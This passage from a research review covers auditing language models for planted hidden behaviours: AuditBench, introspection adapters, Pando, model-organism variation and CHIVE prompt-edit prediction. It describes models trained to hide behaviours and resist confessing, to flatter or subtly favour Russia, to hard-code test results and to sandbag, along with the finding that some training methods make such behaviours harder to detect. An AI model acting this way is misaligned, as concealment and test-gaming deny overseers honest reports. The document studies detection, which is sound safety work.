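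Another of Anthropic's editing experiments provides the best evidence that descriptions can capture more than an activation's identity. When Opus 4.6 was given a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and was asked for an odd one, it nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model along the resulting difference. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but they reply that the activation might represent the task's instructions, or a tendency to give a certain answer, rather than a belief about rewards.

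For many audits, that distinction may not matter, since a causal link is enough to guide further tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this approach fails where it is most needed, because nobody has an independent record of a real model's hidden goals. That seems too pessimistic, because a suspected goal implies behaviour that an auditor can look for in new situations, just as the descriptions of Russian led researchers to look for faulty training data.

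Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. An auditor would edit the part of a description that explains the activation's role and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, the reconstruction score provides no support for that part of the description. If it does, the auditor can steer the model along the difference between the two outputs and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

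## Finding planted behaviours: AuditBench and similar tests

The Marks et al. auditing game used a single model, so its outcome may depend partly on that model's goal. Researchers have since built large sets of models with planted behaviours. They compare tools by giving them to an automated auditor and counting how often it finds the planted behaviour.

### Fifty-six models that hide a behaviour

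For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

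The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 transcripts in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations of PRISM-4, the assistant whose role all the models play.

Many of these models confessed when asked. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confessions on about 9% of test prompts for transcript models and 51% for document models. To train the models not to confess, they used an automated attacker to draw out confessions and another model to rewrite the answers without them. The weaker form of this anti-confession training fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. The stronger form, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say. In the first release, KTO cut confessions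 to about 1 or 2%.

The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to list ten guesses, and a language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 set-ups, or 896 runs per set-up. The scoring is generous, since one right guess among nine wrong ones counts as a success. A developer auditing a real model would still have to work out which guess was right.

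After the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had taught models to add an invented user message to their answers. They retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, so the current success rates differ from the earlier ones.

### Success rates with and without tools

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones that make the model write something other than a normal answer. Text completion has the model continue raw text without chat formatting, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces the opening words of its reply. When the agent wrote its own inputs for these tools, they were no better than chat. When an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, success rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for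 prefilling.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools:

- The SAE tool listed the most active features at layer 50 on 50 fixed prompts, after filtering out groups of features with no common theme.
- The logit lens used activations from the same layer and prompts. It applies the model's final step to an earlier activation to see which tokens that activation favours.
- The activation oracle described layer 40 activations on the same prompts, answering one fixed question five times per token.
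- Honesty steering gave the agent a normal answer and a steered one to any message it sent. The direction came from comparing honest and dishonest responses.
- Prefill steering worked the same way, but its direction came from comparing openings that tend to draw out confessions with harmless ones.

The table shows how the average success rate with these five tools compared with chat alone.

| Behaviour learned from | Anti-confession training | Change with a white-box tool |
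|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Synthetic documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Within 1 point |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowered success by 11 points on the models in the top row, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and prefill steering did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. The hardest models were those trained on transcripts and then with KTO, on which no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

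SAEs did help with one behaviour, a tendency to criticise proposed laws on AI. In a document model with the weaker anti-confession training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, which listed features for AI governance and regulation. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. This model was one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the filter for SAE features. All 12 had the weaker anti-confession training, so tuning may have contributed to the gains on such models. Tuning can't fully explain those gains, because half of the 12 had learned from transcripts, and white-box tools gave no advantage on models trained that way.

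User sampling with an auxiliary model helped the agent audit the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, but no white-box tool did. User sampling helped because the audited model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how that model treated users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the transcript version.

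### Evidence that the agent fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knew the behaviour, judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

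Text completion was a useful tool, but in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they tended to choose openings that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

A noisy tool could also distract the agent from methods that worked. Honesty steering made models claim misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Summaries from Petri, an automated tester that puts a model through preset scenarios, had a similar effect. An agent that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as one with chat alone, and its overall success rate was 30.9%, compared with 35.5% for chat.

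The agent didn't always guess correctly, even when it had relevant evidence. For the model that hard-codes test results, the SAE listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never looked for hard-coding. A judge who already knows the behaviour will see why such a feature matters, and so will overrate the tool.

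Some of the gap may come from differences between the tests. For SAEs, oracles and the logit lens, the tests without an agent used activations from a single prompt asking the model about its goal. The agent received output for 50 prompts, so it had much more to sort through. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that how they packaged a tool for the agent mattered as much as the underlying technique, though they suggest that packaging may matter less as agents become more capable.

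### Differences between tools besides their objectives

The activation oracle's lead over the SAE doesn't show that behaviour prediction is a better training objective than reconstruction, because the tools differed in other ways. They read different layers, and the oracle wrote sentences while the SAE supplied lists of short labels based on what had activated each feature in other text. AuditBench also didn't let the agent ask the oracle its own questions, which is the main reason to use a tool that answers questions. Steering had a different advantage over the SAE, because the researchers calculated its directions from each audited model, whereas the SAE came from the original Llama.

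The interface alone can affect results more than access to white-box tools does. Text completion succeeded about 35% of the time when the agent wrote the inputs and about 58% when an auxiliary model wrote them. That 23-point difference is more than three times the average gain from white-box tools on the most favourable models. AuditBench includes no output-preserving SAEs, parameter decompositions or concept decoders. To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers could train an ordinary SAE and an output-preserving one on the same layer and text, label their features in the same way, and give both to the same agent.

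### Training a tool to report planted behaviours

Another approach trains directly on the auditor's task. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA adapter to work with all of them. If Mᵢ is a model with the behaviour bᵢ and A is the shared adapter, the loss is

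loss = −ln p(description of bᵢ)

where p is the probability that Mᵢ, with A attached, gives when someone asks about its behaviour. Training adjusts only A. A further stage rewards accurate reports over invented ones. The adapter doesn't read activations from outside, as an oracle does. It changes the audited model so that the model describes itself.

On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures predate the KTO correction, so they aren't directly comparable with the 58.0% for text completion. They suggest that an objective close to the audit itself can help, though it requires making hundreds of models from the same base to train on.

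The adapter's main fault is reporting behaviours the model doesn't have. With the adapter, 33% of answers from two models trained to underperform deliberately reported some form of underperformance, but so did about 16% of answers from AuditBench models without that behaviour. The adapter also has a weakness similar to the blind spots in activation oracles. For two AuditBench behaviours, correct reports fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10% when the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour. On the Llama replication of the Marks et al. model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model biases but never the goal of pleasing reward models.

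A developer who already suspects a behaviour can use fine-tuning to test for it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of the parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should pick it up more easily than a control model. With 10 to 20% of a LoRA adapter's parameters free to change, the method separated seven AuditBench versions of Qwen3-14B from the original, using examples that were related to the planted behaviours but not the same. But the researchers chose models that clearly showed their planted behaviours, so the method may work less well when the behaviour is fainter.

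### Pando's decision rules

AuditBench tests whether an auditor can describe a behaviour, but not whether a tool has identified its cause. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in models, so they knew exactly what caused each answer. Each of their 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B reads ten facts, for example about a car, and answers yes or no according to a decision tree that uses one to four of them. They count a tool as useful if it helps predict the model's answers to new inputs.

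Zhong and colleagues also controlled what the model reveals about itself. They trained some models to explain their true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to give a false rule based on other facts. This matters because a white-box tool can seem to work when an auditor could have got the same information just by asking. Call the examples of the model's answers D, its explanation V, the tool's output W, a new input X and the model's answer to that input Y. The researchers prove that, for an ideal predictor, the tool's benefit has a limit:

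gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the tool only repeats text the model has already produced, I and the gain are both zero. If I is 0.02 in natural-log units, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 saw ten examples and the output of one tool, then wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with a margin of about two points either way.

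| Given besides the examples | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it answered truthfully, but was slightly harmful when it didn't. In the other two conditions, the best tools were the gradient, which estimates how strongly each fact affects the answer, and relevance patching, a refinement of it. SAEs, the logit lens and transcoder-based circuit tracing did not reliably help.

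To find out why, Zhong and colleagues scored the importance of each fact with each tool. Whether a fact belonged to the planted rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the gradient's, after allowing for which fact it was and its value. The figure was 2% or less for the logit lens and every version of the SAE scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

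This fits the earlier result that scores based on activity can miss a feature's effect because they leave out the gradient. But ranking the SAE's features by gradient didn't solve the problem here. The SAE came from the original Gemma, so it may have lacked features for the planted rule, or the written descriptions of its features may have been too vague to connect them with particular facts.

The gradient needs no training, but someone must choose an output for it, which is easy when every answer is yes or no. The gradient's advantage was also modest. A simple program with no access to the model's internals took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. The program had the fact that the rule was a tree built in, which helped nearly as much as access to gradients.

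None of the methods got above 61% on rules that used four facts. Relevance patching still identified the relevant facts much better than the examples alone did, but GPT-5.1 couldn't recover the exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues also let an AI research agent try to improve on these results, and it gained one or two points after about 25 hours and 78 attempts.

### One behaviour, many ways of planting it

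On AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for document models with the weaker anti-confession training to 22.2% for transcript models with KTO. Part of this difference could arise because some versions of a behaviour are stronger than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models from two small open models, using seven methods, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

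How easily tools could read the quirk still varied greatly. The ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another, and often between the two base models. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation, though the researchers checked this for only one quirk. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text, a common way to make planted behaviours less obvious, lowered an activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

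Szablewski and colleagues found that planted behaviours were fairly consistently harder to identify when they were worked into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of a model's original training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Most planted behaviours are instead added by fine-tuning a finished model. An activation oracle identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in the DPO models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the trained models.

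The researchers got a similar effect with fewer resources by training 96 further models on the answers of a model that already had a quirk, so that they learned it too. The oracle's accuracy on these was 16.3%, and 5.6% where the first model had learned its quirk through DPO. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on unnaturally written data leaves marks that tools can detect, and that a model doesn't pick up these marks by learning from another model's ordinary answers. If so, some reported successes of white-box tools may come from detecting the style of the training data. The strongest results also generally relied on comparing the model with one that lacked the quirk, which frontier developers may not have.

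Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect how well the tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Pando's models had lost some chat ability, scoring 86% of the original Gemma's level. When the researchers retrained 80 of these models with DPO, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. The logit lens's poor results on Pando may therefore be partly due to damage to the models.

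Models that keep more of their abilities aren't always easier to read, though. Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in models that answer medical questions. A method related to the logit lens revealed more about models with the race bias when they had kept more medical knowledge, but less about models with the gender bias when they had kept better chat ability. The usefulness of the tools also varied by bias. SAE features, honesty steering and the lens method all helped an auditor find the race bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find.

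A ranking of tools based on one set of models may therefore not hold for another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

### A database search as a baseline

Some planted secrets are easy to find without training a tool. Balasubramanian and Feizi's retrieval agent searches a database of activations and their surrounding text. They tested it on the 20 models that hint at a secret word. The agent searches once, using the fine-tuned model's activation, and names the main theme of the texts it finds. It scored 73%, with credit for closely related words such as "music" for "song". An activation oracle scored 80% and an SAE 51%.

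According to the paper's abstract, the agent outperforms both tools at eliciting secrets, but this is true only for the models that hide the user's gender. On those models, the agent scored 94%, the oracle 91% and the SAE 72%. The agent was searching specifically for gender and built a direction from contrasting sentences, so it worked much like a probe. The SAE did no better than chance unless the researchers discarded every feature whose label didn't concern gender.

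A single search recovers most of the oracle's score on secret words, so success at that task is weak evidence that an oracle does more than match activations to familiar text. The search probably works because fine-tuning moves the model's activations towards those for ordinary writing about the secret word, which the database already contains. A habit of praising Anthropic's researchers has no equally obvious counterpart in ordinary writing. Running the retrieval agent on AuditBench would help show which behaviours require a trained tool to detect.

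## Predicting which prompt edits change a model's behaviour

When researchers didn't plant a behaviour themselves and don't know its cause, they can test an explanation by whether it helps people predict how the model will respond to related prompts. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, predictions based on such explanations were right only about 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions.

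This kind of test needs behaviours whose causes are known from experiments. *Would this change your answer?*, released in August 2026, describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated method for collecting such behaviours.

### How renaming two parameters fixed an error

CHIVE starts with prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations. The subject model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows it. An agent based on Opus then runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a separate model applies that question to each answer. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about $2.

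In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, which gives 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows how often it made this mistake after various prompt edits.

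| Prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Both renamed, to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Both renamed, to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
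| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The parameter names clearly matter. Together they suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma's answers seem to follow that suggestion over its own arithmetic. The rest of the script doesn't matter. The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug. That conclusion is too strong, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. The researchers rely only on the measured changes and don't treat the agent's explanations as ground truth.

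Edits can also reveal the cause of a model's choice when its written reasoning gets that cause wrong. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Three tools that didn't improve predictions

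To test interpretability tools, the researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out changes between those limits, because chance differences between batches of 30 answers could easily determine the label. In the Gemma example, a claim about renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" would count as true, one about removing the rest of the script would count as false, and one about asking for bugs would be left out.

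False claims come from hypotheses the agent thought worth testing, so they usually sound reasonable. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it chose a passage and asked its own questions, which AuditBench hadn't allowed. With a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received descriptions of their activations from the NLA or their 15 most active features from the SAE. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors.

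| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either, with or without written reasoning. Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight and found no improvement.

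The tools' output almost never linked a cause to its effect. For 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a judge model looked for any NLA description that stated the connection. It found one for only three claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read. Adding them to its predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

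When the descriptions didn't mention a link, the predictor tended to conclude that there wasn't one. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In an earlier run, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

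Sometimes the NLA did reveal a cause. For example, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeated that idea at every token and didn't mention the surrounding code. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake if given that piece of code alone.

Such successes may be rare because none of the three tools is trained on what happens when something in the prompt changes. They can still find many planted behaviours, because fine-tuning often adds something to the activations that doesn't appear in the prompt. By contrast, the cause of the randomNum error was already in the prompt, and the predictor needed evidence that the names led to the mistake.

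### Limits of the prediction test

Anyone who can prompt the model can run the edit instead of predicting its result. The researchers therefore regard the task as a stand-in for questions that a simple edit can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. If a tool fails on prompt edits, where its answers are easy to check, it deserves less trust on those harder questions. But the task covers only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt. A goal learned in training might not depend on any one phrase, so the result is weaker evidence about audits for hidden goals.

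The tools could only read activations, and the researchers ruled out steering and patching because these would come close to running the experiment. They don't know the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit.

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to check. The CHIVE researchers tested this by asking two older Claude models to guess the causes of four behaviours from the original NLA study, including Opus 4.6's habit of answering English prompts in Russian. For each behaviour, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. If plausible guesses are that easy to produce, picking out the right one matters more. The models were given a clear description of each behaviour, though, and a tool could still help an auditor notice the behaviour in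 the first place.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) partly answer the negative result. They asked two models to judge ethical dilemmas, with or without a remark from the user that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. They appended the same written answer to both versions of the prompt and compared the model's next-token predictions. They then trained a small network to edit the activations halfway through the model so that the predictions under one prompt would match those under the other. On a DeepSeek model, training this network on the KL divergence between the predictions removed 47.8% of the difference. Training it to reconstruct the other prompt's activations removed only 20.4%, and on a Gemma model it could make the match worse.

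Part of the reason is that later layers can still read the user's remark directly from the prompt, so copying the activations after it isn't enough. The comparison also favours the KL version, which was scored on the quantity it was trained to reduce and was allowed to edit more tokens.

Im and colleagues used the trained network to find where the remark had its effect. Much of the effect seemed to pass through the question at the end of the prompt and through filler such as indents and punctuation. Patching the original model's activations at those tokens recovered 16% of the difference in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek, much more than patching random tokens did. So activations can help trace a prompt's influence when the method is trained on the effect of an edit. But the researchers already knew which edit mattered, and they studied only one remark on one dataset.

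### Training on the measured results of edits

The CHIVE researchers also used their experiments to train models to predict the effects of edits to their prompts. After one of its own answers, the model receives a claim about an edit and must reply "Yes" or "No". For example, the claim might be that renaming the parameters would change how often the model makes the randomNum error. Training raises the probability of the reply that matches the measured result.

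This objective is causal because each label comes from an intervention on the prompt. The parameter names and the rest of the script appear together in the original conversation, so finding out which one misleads Gemma requires editing them separately. Training doesn't use activations, so nobody has to choose a layer, fit a dictionary or record internal values. But the method also doesn't show which parts of the model connect a phrase to a behaviour.

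The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 from its own investigations. The second case matters because a developer may have no stronger model to investigate its best one. Both models improved substantially on investigations held out from training, and they also improved on conversations from Petri, an automated tester that supplied none of the training data. On every set, their AUROC was within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation.

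They then tested the predictors on planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. In one test, users gave their opinion on a moral dispute. In the other, a multiple-choice question included a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each predictor answered "Yes" when asked whether removing the hint would change the model's answer.

| Predictor | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Cue mattered | Cue didn't matter |
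|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Training helped in all four comparisons, but unevenly. The larger model still missed most cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer.

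Earlier training of this kind had transferred less widely. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered prompts. When the edit removed a hint, a score accounting for both missed cases and false alarms rose by about 35 points, and the improvement carried over to new hints and datasets. When the altered prompt was a related question, such as one asking for the least instead of the most, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

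Hase and Potts saw no transfer between these two settings. The method also raised the score only from 53% to 57% on hints that argued against an answer. The CHIVE training moved from varied edits to hints, which is probably the easier direction because removing a hint is one kind of edit. It also trained a one-word prediction, while Hase and Potts changed how the model reasons, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that training on varied causes matters.

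### Do trained models have special access to themselves?

A model might predict its own behaviour well because it can draw on its internal state, or because it has learned patterns that any observer could learn. To test which, the CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. In each case, the other model did as well as the model predicting its own behaviour. The models therefore seem to have learned general patterns of behaviour.

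Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a closer connection on narrower tasks. They trained models to say how their answers would change without a hint or other cue, using labels based on the models' behaviour before this training. A KL penalty kept the models' ordinary behaviour close to the original, though it didn't prevent a little drift. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fit its new behaviour better 63 to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Models trained without the penalty explained their old behaviour better than their new behaviour.

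This suggests that developers needn't replace the labels after every small change to the model. In patching experiments, activations that changed a model's answer also tended to change its explanation. Part of that link is expected, since the question about the answer includes the original prompt. The CHIVE researchers tried a similar KL penalty, which preserved the model's behaviour but didn't improve its predictions.

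### Open-ended explanations

A yes-or-no predictor needs someone to propose an edit. An explanation in the model's own words could identify a cause that nobody had considered. The CHIVE researchers therefore also trained the models to write the agent's full report, including each suspected cause and the experiments that supported it.

The results were weaker. On the hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at identifying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% where it hadn't. On held-out investigations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations described specific experiments confidently and often wrongly.

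Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had better results without any special training. They asked 18 models to explain simple decisions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Other models then predicted the decision for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

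The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. The models' explanations produced gains of between 11% and 37%. They were also more useful than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The tasks were also much simpler than CHIVE's, with a short list of facts and two possible decisions.

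### Predicting behaviour from parts that don't cause it

Evidence from inside a model can predict its behaviour on new inputs even if it doesn't identify the cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Strings such as "())(" distinguish the rules because the counts match but the order is wrong.

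Before showing the models any such strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that tracked where a closing bracket came too early. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one of these heads, 96% later applied the nesting rule to most of the new strings. Of the models that did so, 68% had one of these heads.

They then forced all the heads to attend equally to every earlier token. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of bracket-tracking head, as expected if those heads helped carry it out. It strengthened the rule in models with the other type, so those heads had been weakening the behaviour they predicted. In a second experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions. A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but removing it made almost no difference.

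Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is worthwhile even without a causal account. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a warning about where a model may fail. But removing a head because it predicts bad behaviour could make the behaviour worse. Finding the association also required a large set of models and a known pair of rules. For the bracket models, depth and training settings predicted the rule better than the heads did, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.85. The heads did better only for settings missing from the data used to fit the predictors, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the settings alone did little better than chance.
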